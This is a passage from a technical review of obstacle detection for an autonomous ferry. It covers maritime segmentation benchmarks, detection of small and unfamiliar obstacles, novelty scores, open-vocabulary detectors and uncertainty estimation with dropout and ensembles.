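| DSOS-Net | 2026 contest, low-power winner | 62.6 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 93.8 |

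From KNet to WaterFormer, mIoU rose by about one point, while the share of missed obstacles fell from 20% to 12%. This is real progress, but some of it may come from tuning to these test images, since teams could upload entries daily and see each entry's score.

WaterFormer's figures are still the newest from these contests for a network with no limit on computing power. The April 2026 report by Kiefer and colleagues covers only low-power and panoptic networks on LaRS. In the year's second report, *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) describe contests on finding divers with sonar, restoring and labelling underwater images, and working out a boat's movement from video, but none on detecting obstacles at the water surface.

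The low-power networks miss about 30% of obstacles, two and a half times as many as WaterFormer. A ferry has more electrical power to spare than a two-metre boat. WaterFormer's 1.7 images a second might also be fast enough for a ferry, since at 8 knots it moves about 2.4 metres between images. Nobody seems to have tried this on a ferry.

Panoptic scores are much lower, partly for reasons that matter little to a ship. Panoptic quality multiplies a score for how closely the outlines of matched objects fit by an F1-like score for finding and naming objects, and averages the result over 11 classes. The best network in the 2023 paper scored 41.7%. The 2026 contest winner scored 53.5%, slightly less than the 2025 winner's 53.9%. *PanSR* (2024), which the organisers entered out of competition in both years, scored 57.3%. It scored 95.4% on water, sky and fixed structures, but only 43.0% on the eight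 obstacle classes.

A network's panoptic score drops when it labels a row boat as a paddle board or merges two neighbouring boats into one. A score that treats all obstacles as one class is more useful for judging whether the network can tell that something is in the way. When Žust and colleagues rescored their best panoptic network, a version of Mask2Former, this way, its F1 was 71.1%, close to KNet's.

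### Small obstacles

MODS has the clearest figures by obstacle size. The table shows the share of obstacles that the five best networks found, with size measured in pixels of a 1,278 × 958 image.

| Obstacle size | Whole image | Within 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Under 255 pixels | 73–84% | 57–74% |
| 255 to 900 | 96–98% | 74–92% |
| 900 to 2,500 | 98–99% | 93–97% |
| 2,500 to 10,000 | 98–99% | 98–99% |

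The networks detect small obstacles near the boat less reliably than obstacles of the same pixel size further away. A distant object of 200 pixels may well be a boat, but an object that covers 200 pixels at 10 metres is physically small, and perhaps mostly under water. That would explain the difference, but Bovcon and colleagues don't test it. Fewer than 1% of the smallest obstacles that the networks found were within 15 metres. False detections are also common at this size. Within 15 metres, 72% of the smallest obstacles that WaSR reported were false, and the share was higher for the other four networks.

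The LaRS papers chart their results by obstacle size. In the 2026 report, the smallest size group contains the most obstacles and has the lowest detection rate for every network. A LaRS F1 score therefore largely reflects performance on small obstacles, where the networks also differ most. WaterFormer beat its rivals by a wide margin on very small obstacles, and PanSR leads the panoptic networks because it also does better on them.

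The container may be harder to detect than its area suggests. Through the ferry's assumed camera, at the resolution of the MODS images, it would cover about 570 pixels at 80 metres, and the five networks found at least 96% of obstacles in that size group. But the container would be 83 pixels wide and only 7 high, and WaSR shrinks the image before processing it. A buoy of the same area is more compact and usually brightly coloured. The 96% also comes mainly from kinds of object that were in the networks' training data.

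### Types of obstacle and kinds of scene

The same five networks found 97% to 98% of vessels in MODS, 89% to 93% of people and 78% to 87% of "other" obstacles. WaSR had the lowest rate for "other" obstacles. These obstacles make up more than half of all those labelled, and a rough calculation suggests that they account for about nine in ten of WaSR's misses.

Size probably explains much of the difference between vessels and "other" obstacles, so the difference is weak evidence that networks overlook unusual things. The "other" category includes every buoy, and buoys are small. Inside the danger zone, where obstacles look larger, WaSR's rate for "other" rises from 78% to 88%, while its rate for vessels stays at 97%. Bovcon and colleagues don't break the results down by size and type together, which would show how much of the difference is due to size.

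Žust and colleagues examined how Mask2Former labelled each category of obstacle in LaRS. It often labelled rarer obstacles as boat or ship, the most common category. It also labelled many small buoys, swimmers and animals as water, which is far more dangerous. Where it had no sufficiently confident answer, it used the label "void", which made up about 24% of its output on floating obstacles. Žust and colleagues counted void as obstacle in the rescoring that gave an F1 of 71.1%, and a ship's software could follow the same cautious rule.

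The results by scene are fairly encouraging for a ferry at dusk, since the networks did slightly better at dusk than in daylight, though much worse at night. Rivers were harder than lakes and seas. Strong reflections lowered scores a lot, but moderate ones did not. Scores were lowest in rain, with dirty lenses, and where plants or debris floated in the water. Fog was among the easier conditions on average, but in one image with only slight fog, several networks, including KNet, labelled a large stretch of land as water. All the methods made a similar mistake with distant land in three MODS sequences.

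### Why these scores don't measure novelty

The LaRS test set mostly contains new examples of familiar kinds of obstacle. No video contributes to both training and test images, so the individual obstacles are new to the networks, but both sets include boats, buoys, swimmers and animals. Žust and colleagues also split the images so that both sets have similar kinds of scene.

The "other" category doesn't solve this. Žust and colleagues publish three-class training labels that give "other" objects the same obstacle label as boats, so a network learns from both. Some "other" objects in the test set may be unlike anything in training, but nobody has marked which ones.

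The nearest thing to a novelty test is an experiment in the 2023 paper. Žust and colleagues trained KNet on older collections and then tested it on LaRS:

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea only (MaSTr1325) | 28.2% | 69.9% | 40.2% |
| River only (ROSEBUD) | 30.1% | 57.2% | 39.5% |
| Both of these, plus 153 difficult inland scenes | 55.0% | 67.5% | 60.6% |
| LaRS | 67.6% | 80.4% | 73.4% |

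When the network was trained only on images from the sea, the share of obstacles it missed rose from 20% to 30%, and the share of its reported obstacles that were false rose from 32% to 72%. Apparently the main problem was that it mistook unfamiliar water for obstacles. This mistake also keeps recall higher than it would otherwise be, because a network that marks more of the image as obstacles will cover more real ones by chance.

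The experiment cannot show how much unfamiliar objects reduce recall, because the older collections differ from LaRS in places, cameras and number of images as well as in obstacles. Any of these differences could cause a drop in recall.

### Withholding a category

A cleaner test would keep the scenes the same and remove one kind of obstacle from training. The category labels in LaRS make this possible. With animals as the example, it would go like this:

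1. Train one network on all the training images.
2. Train a second on the same images, but mark the pixels of every animal as "ignore", so that they have no effect on training.
3. Adjust the two networks until they produce the same number of false obstacles on the test images, for instance by adding a small amount to one network's raw obstacle score.
4. Compare how many of the animals in the test images each network finds.

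If the first network found 80% of the animals and the second 60%, unfamiliarity would have lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The animals, their sizes and the light would be the same for both, so none of these could explain the difference. A third network, trained with an equal number of randomly chosen obstacles set to "ignore", would show how much of the drop came from having fewer examples.

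The test's result depends on how the researchers carry out step 2. If they relabelled the animals as water, the second network would learn to overlook them, and the test would exaggerate the problem. If they deleted every image with an animal in it, they would also remove riverbanks and ponds, which would again make it hard to separate the effect of new scenes from that of new objects.

A brief search found no published study that did this for water segmentation. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* does part of this, since its anomalies fit none of the training classes, but it covers roads.

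The result would depend heavily on which category is withheld from training. Mask2Former often confused boats, row boats, paddle boards and floats with one another, so a network that has never trained on paddle boards could probably find them from their resemblance to the other three. Withholding all four categories would be a harder test, and closer to the container's case. Because the test labels are secret, outside researchers would have to set aside some of the 2,803 images with public labels, and these might include too few examples of the rarer categories for a meaningful result.

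Pretraining complicates the result further. The huge photo collections used to pretrain the leading networks' encoders surely include animals and probably shipping containers. The test would therefore measure how well a network handles a category that nobody has labelled as an obstacle, which is easier than handling one it has never seen. Such pretraining could be an advantage at sea. One of the top three panoptic entries in 2025 used a network trained to match pictures with text, and the organisers thought such knowledge might help with rare cases. Its panoptic quality was 49.7%, about four points below the winner's, and the report gives no separate score for rare objects.

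## Scores that mark an object or image region as unknown

Water segmentation can show that something is ahead of a ferry, but not whether the detector's label for it is reliable. Novelty scores are meant to indicate this, and the software marks an object as unknown if its score is above a threshold. The three best-known scores use numbers that the network already produces, so developers can often add them without retraining it.

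### Softmax and energy

The simplest score is one minus the largest of the softmax shares p_k:

softmax score = 1 − max_k p_k

The energy score uses the raw scores f_k instead:

E = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

A high raw score for any class makes the energy strongly negative, so energy rises when no class fits well. The table compares the two scores on three invented objects.

| Object | Raw scores (vessel, buoy, person) | Largest share | Softmax score | Energy |
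|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vessel | 9, 6, 5 | 94% | 0.06 | −9.1 |
| Distant boat that could be a buoy | 8, 8, 2 | 50% | 0.50 | −8.7 |
| Container | 4, 1, 0 | 94% | 0.06 | −4.1 |

The container and the ordinary vessel get the same softmax score because softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Adding 5 to every raw score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels out. The container's raw scores were all low, indicating little evidence for any known class, but the score for "vessel" was far enough above the others that softmax gave it 94%. Energy also depends on how large the raw scores are, so an energy threshold of −6 would flag only the container. A softmax threshold of 0.2 would instead flag only the distant boat, which belongs to a known class but is hard to identify.

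Energy also fails if an unknown object gets high raw scores, which can easily happen. In most classifiers, each raw score is a weighted sum of the features that describe the object. Training pushes the correct class's score far above the others, and the training images usually include nothing for which every class should score low. Suppose long straight edges raise the score for "vessel", and the container's edges are longer and straighter than any ship's. If this doubled all the features, the raw scores would rise from 4, 1 and 0 to about 8, 2 and 0. The share for "vessel" would rise to 99.7%, and the energy would fall to −8.0, which is well within the range of familiar objects.

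### Distance to the known classes

The third score measures whether the features themselves are unusual. Developers run the training images through the network and record the features of every object, usually from the layer just before the raw scores. For each class c they compute the average μ_c and a matrix Σ_c that describes how the features vary around it. For a new object with features z, the software then computes the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

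d_c = √[ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ]

The novelty score is the smallest of these distances. If the features vary independently, d_c is the ordinary distance with each feature measured in standard deviations.

Suppose there are only two features. Vessels average 6 on the first and 2 on the second, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Buoys average 1 and 5, with the same standard deviations. The container measures 6 and 4. It matches the average vessel on the first feature but is four standard deviations away on the second, so its distance to the vessels is 4. Its distance to the buoys is √(5² + 2²), or 5.4. Its score is the smaller distance, 4. If the vessels follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 2.4 of their average, and a threshold of 2.4 would flag the container.

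That threshold also flags 5% of ordinary vessels. Montoya and colleagues set the threshold for every method they tested so that 95% of known objects passed. In a harbour with 20 boats in view, this would mean about one false flag per image. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes the same trade-off in a detector that also models each class as clusters of features. Up to a point, relabelling more detections as unknown reduced total errors. Beyond that point, the method mislabelled more known objects than it correctly relabelled unknown ones.

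Distance scores seem to work better than softmax and energy scores for very unfamiliar objects. In tests by Montoya and colleagues, the methods that flagged about 9% of the least similar objects, rather than 3%, all used features or other internal values of the network. But the researchers could not compute these scores for YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, because it has no separate set of features for each box.

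A distance score also depends on which features the network has learned. If those features only separate vessels from buoys and people, a container and a barge may have nearly the same feature values, and no formula can then distinguish them.

### What happened on ship images

Becktor and colleagues tested such scores on a classifier for the ferry's seven classes. They used cropped images of single objects, so the test did not cover finding the objects. The "unknown" images showed textures, house numbers and general scenes. The table gives the missed-novelty rate at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, for the ship classifier and for one trained on small everyday photographs.

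| Method | Everyday photographs | Ship images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 52% | 55% |
| Energy, after training with virtual outliers | 24% | 32% |
| The same, with logit normalisation | 13% | 89% |

Virtual outliers are artificial points at the sparse outer edges of each class's cluster of features. The network learns to give these points a different energy from real examples. Logit normalisation scales the raw scores to a common length during training, which is meant to prevent overconfidence. It nearly halved the misses on everyday photographs, but on ship images it made the score almost useless. Becktor and colleagues suspect the cause is the ship dataset, which is small and uneven, with 3,020 training images of commercial vessels and 566 of green buoys.

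A developer who chose a method by its results on everyday photographs would therefore have picked the worst one for ships. Even the 32% is probably optimistic for a ferry, since a container looks much more like a boat than a house number does. *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods* (Ward, Borden and colleagues, 2021) addresses the harder, more realistic problem of vessel types absent from training.

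### Scoring every pixel

A segmentation network produces raw scores for every pixel, so software can compute a novelty score for each pixel. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) lists several such scores. One minus the largest softmax share works as it does for whole objects. The entropy of the shares, −Σ p_k log p_k, is highest when they are equal. The negative of the largest raw score behaves much like energy. If the network has a "void" class, that class's share can serve as the novelty score.

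These scores keep information that ordinary segmentation discards. In the earlier example, segmentation labeled the cell on the container's edge as water with a share of only 58%, so its softmax score is 0.42, compared with perhaps 0.01 for open water. However, the shaded face of a wave could score as high as the container's edge.

Most work on anomaly segmentation has used road scenes, where some methods now far outperform the basic scores. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports results on street images with unfamiliar objects pasted in. At thresholds that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels, maximum softmax also flagged 23% of the ordinary pixels, Mahalanobis distance flagged 12%, and OoDDINO flagged 0.3%. Many of the stronger methods use outlier exposure, which is extra training on images with artificial anomalies.

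PixOOD does without artificial anomalies. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe how it works:

1. DINOv2, the pretrained encoder that several leading water-segmentation networks also use, splits the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and describes each one with a list of features.
2. For each known class, such as road or vegetation, the software has stored 1,000 typical lists of features, called prototypes. It measures the patch's distance to the nearest one and also computes a raw score for the class.
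3. It checks how well this pair of numbers fits the class. The result F_c is the share of ordinary patches from the class that fit no better than the new one.
4. The novelty score is 1 − max_c F_c. If a patch fits "road" no better than the worst 2% of road patches, and fits every other class even worse, its score is 0.98.

de Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on real photographs of obstacles on roads. They also tested it on railway images with obstacles added by software, after retraining it on ordinary railway scenes.

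| Test images | Area scored | Average precision | Ordinary pixels flagged when catching 95% of anomalous ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Road and pavement only | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| Roads | Whole image | 0.2% | 70.5% |
| Railways | Whole image | 43.6% | 30.1% |

The first two rows come from the same network and photographs. Road benchmarks usually ignore everything outside the road, so they don't count false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. A system in a vehicle has to process the whole image or find the road for itself.

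On a ship, the area that a segmentation network labels as navigable water could replace the road mask. The combination looks promising because each method could catch obstacles the other misses. If the segmentation network mistakes the container for water, the container stays inside the mask, where the anomaly score could still flag it. PixOOD would also be fairly easy to adapt, since it needs only images of ordinary crossings with the usual classes labelled. It should be fast enough, as de Martino and colleagues ran it at 75 images a second on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots.

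The low false-alarm rates would probably not carry over to water, which varies far more than asphalt. The prototypes for water would have to include enough wakes, reflections and low sun, but if they were too varied, they might also match a dark, wet container. Other methods rebuild the image from the predicted classes and flag whatever differs from the original. According to de Martino and colleagues, these methods tend to raise false alarms on complex or repetitive textures, and the texture of water is often both.

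Small objects are also difficult. In a 640-pixel-wide image from the ferry's assumed camera, the container at 80 metres is about 42 pixels wide and 3 or 4 high. It crosses about three of PixOOD's patches but fills only a quarter of their height, so each patch is mostly water. Enlarging the image to 1,792 pixels helps, but the container still doesn't fill the height of a patch. On the railway images, the average precision of a version with larger patches fell from 57% at 1,792 pixels to 11% at 640.

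### An object without a box gets no score

Object scores cover only what a detector has already found, unlike per-pixel scores, which cover the whole image. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), for example, defines the task as a yes-or-no decision about each detected object. If a detector draws boxes around 20 of 100 unknown objects, a perfect novelty score flags all 20, and a score with 70% recall on them flags 14. Improving the second score can add at most six objects. The other 80 can be flagged only if the detector finds them.

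Even much more powerful models do not remove this limit if they only check existing boxes, because a container without a box is never checked. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses SAM 3, a large model that outlines whatever matches a written phrase. The software gives SAM 3 the names of the known classes and marks a detected object as unknown if SAM 3 finds nothing where the detector has drawn the box. This can expose a wrong name, although in one of the failures the check accepted a pineapple that the detector had called a potted plant.

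Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the detector's confidence cutoff so that more faint objects would receive a novelty score. Another approach is to train a detector to propose objects without assigning them classes. *SalienDet* (2023), developed for road scenes, generates such proposals and compares them with the labelled objects in the training images. A proposal becomes a training example of "unknown" if its intersection over union with every labelled object is 0.3 or less.

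At sea, both remedies can raise false alarms on the water itself. A patch of foam doesn't look like a vessel, a buoy or a person, so it rightly gets a high novelty score. But the score can only show that something is not a known object, not that it is an object at all. If the cutoff is lowered, the software needs another way to filter out the foam.

### MarUCOD

Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MarUCOD*, combine a detector, a segmentation network and a novelty test in one maritime system. They designed it for military use, to find suspicious objects in sea areas. After some preprocessing, the system has three main steps:

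1. A detector runs with a low threshold and keeps everything in the foreground that looks like an object. This produces boxes for faint and unfamiliar things, but also for many ordinary ones, especially on land.
2. A segmentation network finds the coastal land, and the software discards the boxes there. Yoon and colleagues trained this network with a contrastive separation loss, which seems to have a similar purpose to the separation loss in WaSR.
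3. A discriminator sorts the remaining objects into known and unknown with bisecting K-means clustering. This starts with all examples in one group, splits it in two around two centres, then keeps splitting groups until there are enough. An object that fits none of the groups of known objects would presumably count as unknown. No examples of unknown objects are necessary for this.

The abstract claims a high detection rate with minimal false positives and better results than the baselines. But it gives no figures and doesn't identify the data or the baselines, so it isn't enough to judge whether the system would suit a ferry.

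An object has to pass all three steps, so the overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each step. To take invented rates, if the detector boxed 80% of unknown floating objects, the land filter kept 95% of those, and the clustering recognised 80% of the objects kept as unknown, the system would flag 61% overall. A useful evaluation would report each step separately because the remedies differ, and generating more candidates, for example, would help the first step but not the third.

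The land filter is riskier for a ferry than for a surveillance system. A ferry spends part of every trip close to a quay, where segmentation can merge a floating object with the shore, and the filter would then delete the object's box. The filter also doesn't remove false boxes on wakes, because wakes lie in the water. Clustering would have to handle those, and it might well mark them as unknown objects.

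For steering, the last step matters less than the first two because missing an object is usually worse than misnaming it. The "unknown" mark is useful mainly for keeping the planner from relying on the object to give way and for showing an operator where to look.

### Asking for objects by name

Open-vocabulary detectors accept written names instead of a fixed list of classes. They learn from huge collections of images and text to produce similar features for an image region and a phrase that describes it. A developer can type "floating container" and get bounding boxes without training the detector on containers. This is called zero-shot detection, and it appears to solve the problem of detecting obstacles that no dataset labels, such as tree trunks and containers.

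In *CANSURF*, Aljundi, Elemam and colleagues (2026) tried it on drinks cans floating in water, mostly in swimming pools. The cans took up less than 5% of each test image.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, trained on floating cans | 90% | 90% | 134 |
| YOLOv11, trained on cans but not floating ones | 31% | 4% | 134 |
| YOLO-World, given the name | 46% | 20% | 76 |
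| Grounding DINO, given the name | 9% | 20% | 1.9 |

The two open-vocabulary detectors missed four cans in five. Adding synonyms such as "soda can" and "beverage can" raised YOLO-World's recall by only about 5%. But both found five times as many cans as a detector trained to recognise cans in ordinary photographs, so their broad training helped in an unfamiliar setting. The specialised detector's 90% is probably too high, because Aljundi and colleagues put frames from the same videos into both the training and validation sets.

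Two other collections include objects on or near water. *WasteBench* (2026) covers rubbish on conveyor belts, on the ground, in water and in aerial images. The best open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, had a mean average precision of 42% at one level of the list of waste types and 19% at the next. *RampWatch*, which uses surveillance cameras at boat ramps, reports that standard detectors find small recreational boats poorly, particularly when they work from free text. Small boats are common objects, which suggests that these detectors would also do poorly on unusual ones.

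Results are much better for naming large objects that other sensors have already located. In *Persistent Metric-Semantic Maritime Scene Memory from Open-Vocabulary 3D Scene Graphs*, Christensen, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) mapped a canal from a boat with a camera and lidar, and combined descriptions from many images of each object. For separate objects such as moored boats, the descriptions matched the correct class in 99.1% of cases, as long as the map contained enough lidar points on the object. But the researchers left small and uncertain objects unlabelled, so the figure doesn't cover objects like a low container or a log.

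Drone images are less relevant to a ferry but show further weaknesses of open-vocabulary detectors. On 74 images of a maritime scene, *InstructSAM* (2025) found that a detector of this kind trained on aerial images detected only the boats and had trouble even with docks and cars. It also notes that such detectors need a different confidence threshold for each dataset, which is hard to set for objects nobody has seen yet. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five detectors on general aerial images with 80 class names, and the best reached an F1 of 28%. Cutting the list to about three names per image improved results fifteenfold, so the detectors were mostly confusing the names with one another. Such confusion matters less for collision avoidance, and a short list of broad names would probably work better than a long list of specific ones.

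Naming classes in free text doesn't remove the problem of the closed list, because somebody still has to write the list. *OOVDet* (2026) found that its baseline open-vocabulary detector often gave objects outside the list one of the listed names with high confidence, the same error that occurs with a seven-class softmax. In WasteBench, Florence-2 returned at least one box for every request, even when the object was absent, so a ferry that used it to look for containers would get an alarm on every image. Qwen3-VL returned no boxes when the object was absent.

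A more promising use is to identify what is not an obstacle. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (2026) used zero-shot models to find the shoreline, from which a boat can work out its position. To get around a fault shared by nearly all the segmentation pipelines they compared, the researchers had the models label only water and sky, and treated every other pixel as land. A ferry could treat any leftover patch surrounded by water as a possible obstacle without identifying it. A container that the model mistook for water would still be missed, as it is with WaSR. SAM 3 did not need this workaround, but it was among the largest and most computationally intensive models in the comparison.

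## Uncertainty estimates from vessel detectors

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from a detector's limited view of an object. At dusk, for example, a boat 800 metres away may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell a kayak from a buoy. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data. A container 80 metres away may be perfectly visible, but a ferry's detector can still be uncertain about it if its training data included no containers.

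*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) explains that aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the true probabilities were known. More training images therefore cannot remove it, though a closer look or a better camera might. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as developers add the right training images, so it is the kind that might reveal an unknown obstacle. An ordinary detector run once combines the two in one confidence score. The methods below separate them by comparing several predictions for the same image.

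### Several answers from one image

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at every step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, so each run, or pass, uses a slightly different network. Miller and colleagues were the first to use it to estimate the uncertainty of boxes. The procedure is:

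1. The software runs the same image through the detector, typically 5 to 20 times. Each pass produces its own list of boxes.
2. It groups boxes from different passes that overlap enough to be the same object.
3. Within each group, it averages the class shares and the box coordinates. The differences between passes give the uncertainty.

A deep ensemble replaces the passes with separately trained networks. The networks have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and is trained on the images in a different order. The grouping and averaging stay the same.

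The master's thesis *Uncertainty Estimation for Single Stage Object Detection* (Mielke, 2025) tested both ensembles and dropout in the popular detector YOLOv8, using everyday photographs. The ensemble's estimates began to settle at about 15 networks and were still shifting slightly at 20. Dropout came close to the ensemble only when it was applied in the head, the last part of the detector, and only when it switched off 30% or more of the units there. Dropout in earlier parts underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

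That result could reduce the computation dropout needs, because the software can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the head. But the best place for dropout depends on the detector. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) got better estimates with dropout in the early layers of one detector and the late layers of another. They also had to retrain their detectors with dropout switched on, because detectors with too little retraining tolerated almost no dropout.

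### One pass and its cost

*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) gets several predictions from a single pass through a detector of the DETR family. These detectors use a set of learned queries, each of which searches the image's features for one object. A common way to speed up training is to train several sets of queries and keep only one. GroupEnsemble keeps five and stops them from exchanging information, so each set produces its own complete list of boxes.

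The table shows results on real street images with eight known classes. The quality score measures both how well a detector finds objects and how good its uncertainty estimates are, and higher is better. The times were measured on a powerful graphics card and cover only the decoder, the part of the detector that processes the queries.

| Method | Decoder time | Parameters | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
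| Ordinary detector | 10.7 ms | 43.2 million | 9.4 |
| Dropout, five answers | 18.4 ms | 43.2 million | 18.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 53.4 ms | 89.3 million | 19.3 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million | 18.8 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 18.4 ms | 43.5 million | 21.4 |

The dropout version is fast because Yang and colleagues computed its five predictions in parallel, whereas they ran the ensemble's networks one after another. The ensemble would have been even slower if its networks had not shared an encoder, the part that extracts the features.

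Small ship computers can do less work in parallel. eWaSR, the segmentation network for small boats, processes 5.5 images a second on a smart camera. A detector of the same speed that needed ten full passes per image would take 1.8 seconds, during which the ferry would travel about 7.5 metres. A ferry can carry a larger computer, so this delay probably matters more for small unmanned boats.

Other single-pass methods, such as evidential models, look less promising. An evidential model is a single network trained to output a distribution over possible class probabilities. In tests by Hofman and colleagues on everyday photographs, evidential models were among the worst methods at detecting unfamiliar images.

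### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how evenly a set of class shares is spread. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Suppose that pass t gives the shares p⁽ᵗ⁾ and that p̄ is their average over T passes. The predictive entropy, H(p̄), measures the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual passes measures the aleatoric part. The difference between them is the mutual information, which measures the epistemic part:

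MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

The table works through some invented cases with only two classes, vessel and buoy.

| Share for "vessel" | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in every pass | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 100% in half the passes, 0% in the rest | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% in half the passes, 10% in the rest | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
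| 99% in every pass | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

In the first two rows the average is 50% vessel and 50% buoy, so both have the same predictive entropy. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, compares the first row to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the second to doctors who are each confident but disagree about the illness.

Only disagreement between passes indicates missing training data. Each pass uses a version of the network that fits the training images reasonably well. If those images were enough to identify such an object, all the versions should have learned the same answer. Their answers conflict, so the images were not enough, and labelled examples of the object would rule out some versions. When every version gives 50/50, they have all learned that vessels and buoys are equally likely to look like this, and more images of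 distant specks would only confirm it.

The rule isn't perfect, because every version of the network might place a new object midway between vessel and buoy, and its mutual information would then be zero despite the missing data. The last row of the table is more worrying, because confident agreement looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Position and size

The same split works for boxes. To estimate the aleatoric part, developers can add an output that predicts the variance σ² of each box coordinate. Mielke trained this output with the loss

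L = ½ exp(−s) (y − ŷ)² + ½ s

where y is the correct coordinate, ŷ is the predicted one and s is the logarithm of σ². A larger s reduces the penalty for a wrong coordinate but increases the second term. The loss is smallest when σ² equals the typical squared error, so the network learns to predict a large variance for blurred or hidden edges without anyone labelling them as uncertain.

If pass t predicts a coordinate μ_t with variance σ_t², and μ̄ is the average of the coordinates, the total variance is

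(1/T) Σ_t σ_t² + (1/T) Σ_t (μ_t − μ̄)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Suppose every pass places the bottom edge of a box at pixel row 500 with a standard deviation of 8 pixels. The aleatoric variance is then 64 and the epistemic variance is 0. If half the passes instead place the edge at row 492 and half at row 508, each with almost no variance, the aleatoric variance is close to 0 and the epistemic variance is 64. The same calculation applies to box width and height.

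An error of 8 pixels matters because a single camera can estimate distance from how far an object's waterline lies below the horizon. With a level camera 5 metres above the water and an image 1,278 pixels wide, the waterline of the container at 80 metres is 69 pixels below the horizon. An 8-pixel error would change the estimated distance to 72 or 90 metres, depending on its direction.

Unstable boxes are a weak sign of novelty, however. Yang and colleagues mention partly hidden objects and cluttered backgrounds as causes, and a familiar boat moored in a marina can be partly hidden against a cluttered background. An unfamiliar object, such as a container with sharp edges on calm water, might get nearly the same box in every pass.

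### Disagreement lost in the merging

Grouping boxes from different passes can hide the disagreement that the passes were meant to reveal. Yang and colleagues group boxes only if they have the same class name, as does *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which tests dropout and ensembles in 3D object detection. Suppose ten passes find the container, and five call it a commercial vessel and five a leisure craft, all with complete confidence. Grouping by class name produces two overlapping boxes, each based on five passes that agree, so the mutual information within each is zero. Over all ten passes, it would be 1 bit. Mielke's software avoids this problem by grouping boxes by overlap alone.

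GroupEnsemble partly compensates by multiplying a box's confidence by the share of query sets that found it. A container that only two of the five sets detect keeps 40% of its highest confidence. But a low-confidence box might then fall below the detector's cutoff and be discarded.

*Query2Uncertainty* deletes any box that appears in only one pass, and Mielke required an object to be detected in at least half the passes. Such rules remove random errors, but they could also remove a container detected in only 6 of 20 passes, even though those intermittent detections might be the best available warning. A ship's software could keep the removed boxes on a separate list for the operator, though foam and glitter would presumably fill much of it.

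### Dropout and outlier detection on SHIPS

Becktor and colleagues ran an early test of these ideas on maritime images. Their SHIPS collection has about 11,000 training images and 3,000 test images in the ferry's seven classes. To build it, they took part of an existing collection of boats and buoys, gave the objects more specific labels, and added images from Singapore, photographs and video of the Limfjord, and relevant pictures from general collections such as ImageNet.

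The classifier, a standard image network called a Wide ResNet, labelled 97.6% of the test images correctly. The researchers trained it with the virtual outliers described earlier and scored images by energy. They then ran it five or ten times on each image, with dropout switching off 10% of the units. Large differences between the resulting energy scores are a further warning. The paper calls dropout's measure aleatoric and the energy score epistemic, roughly the reverse of the usual terms.

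The outliers came from six standard test sets:

- Textures, which shows surfaces and patterns
- SVHN, which shows house numbers
- Places365, which shows general scenes
- LSUN, also scenes, in a cropped version and a resized version that count as two sets
- iSUN, natural scenes from an eye-tracking collection

The next table gives the results on ship images, averaged over these sets. The missed-novelty rate is FPR95 with ship images as the positive class, and the false-alarm rate is FPR95 with outliers as the positive class.

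| Method | Missed-novelty rate | False-alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 54.7% | 48.6% | 87.6% |
| Virtual outliers | 32.3% | 44.2% | 90.5% |
| Virtual outliers, 5 dropout passes | 31.3% | 41.2% | 92.4% |
| Virtual outliers, 10 dropout passes | 30.6% | 39.4% | 92.4% |
| Virtual outliers and logit normalisation | 89.0% | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| The same, 10 dropout passes | 76.3% | 62.5% | 79.9% |

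The paper's main result is a 44% reduction in FPR95, the missed-novelty rate, compared with the unmodified classifier. Nearly all of the reduction came from the virtual outliers. Running ten dropout passes took ten times the computation and lowered the missed-novelty rate by less than two points. It lowered the false-alarm rate by almost five points, but a monitor that flags 39% of ordinary ship images would still be unusable on its own.

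On small everyday photographs, where logit normalisation had worked well, adding ten dropout passes lowered the average missed-novelty rate only slightly, from 13% to 12%. The full method missed 0.1% of the cropped LSUN scenes but 24% of the textures and 32% of the Places365 scenes. Results on a ferry would likewise depend heavily on what the new object looks like.

These tests started from ready-made image crops. A full detector first has to find the object, place a box around it, separate it from foam and merge the boxes from several passes, and any of these steps could fail on a container. The SHIPS results therefore give some idea of how well the last step might work if the earlier ones succeed.

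### Full detectors at sea

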